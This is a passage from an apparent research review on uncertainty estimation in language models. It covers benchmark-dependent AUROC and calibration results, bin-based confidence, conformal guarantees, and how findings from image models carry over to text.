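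*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) tested uncertainty methods on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, answering without reasoning, and found that results depended strongly on the benchmark. Semantic density, which compares an answer's meaning with those of other samples, had an AUROC of 0.76 on one benchmark and 0.54 on another. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.47 to 0.60. On the hardest benchmark, accuracy stayed below 4% on average even after rejecting uncertain answers, because the model gave hardly any correct answers. Methods that ranked answers well could still be poorly calibrated. Semantic density had a calibration error of 0.37 on the benchmark where its AUROC was 0.76.

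Vashurin and colleagues use held-out answers for calibration. One of their methods sorts these answers into bins by uncertainty and reports the average quality in each bin as the confidence. If 80% of the answers in a bin were right, a new answer in that bin gets a confidence of 0.8. Users can interpret this number, but every answer in a bin gets the same one.

### Which earlier findings carry over

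Several findings for language models are similar to those for image and tabular models. Ten samples can agree on a false answer, much as the nine crash-simulation networks agreed on a wrong curve. Embedding regression performed worse on new datasets, as many methods did under distribution shift. The conformal guarantee still holds in full because its proof uses only the ranks of the scores, but it has the same weaknesses when conditions change.

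The main evidence for deep ensembles is harder to apply to language models. None of the 29 methods in LM-Polygraph compares separately trained models. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cites Kirsch's finding that epistemic uncertainty collapses in implicit ensembles of large models, but Kirsch's experiments used image classifiers, so they don't show whether the same happens in language models.

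Density scores were good at detecting unfamiliar images but often poor at ranking errors. The example of the obscure poet suggests a similar gap for text, but one example is not enough to measure it. Results on image attacks are also hard to transfer to text, because those attacks change pixel values within a small radius, and rephrasing a question has no such natural measure of size. Farquhar and colleagues varied only the random seed, so their results do not show whether semantic entropy would withstand a prompt written to make a model repeat the same false answer.
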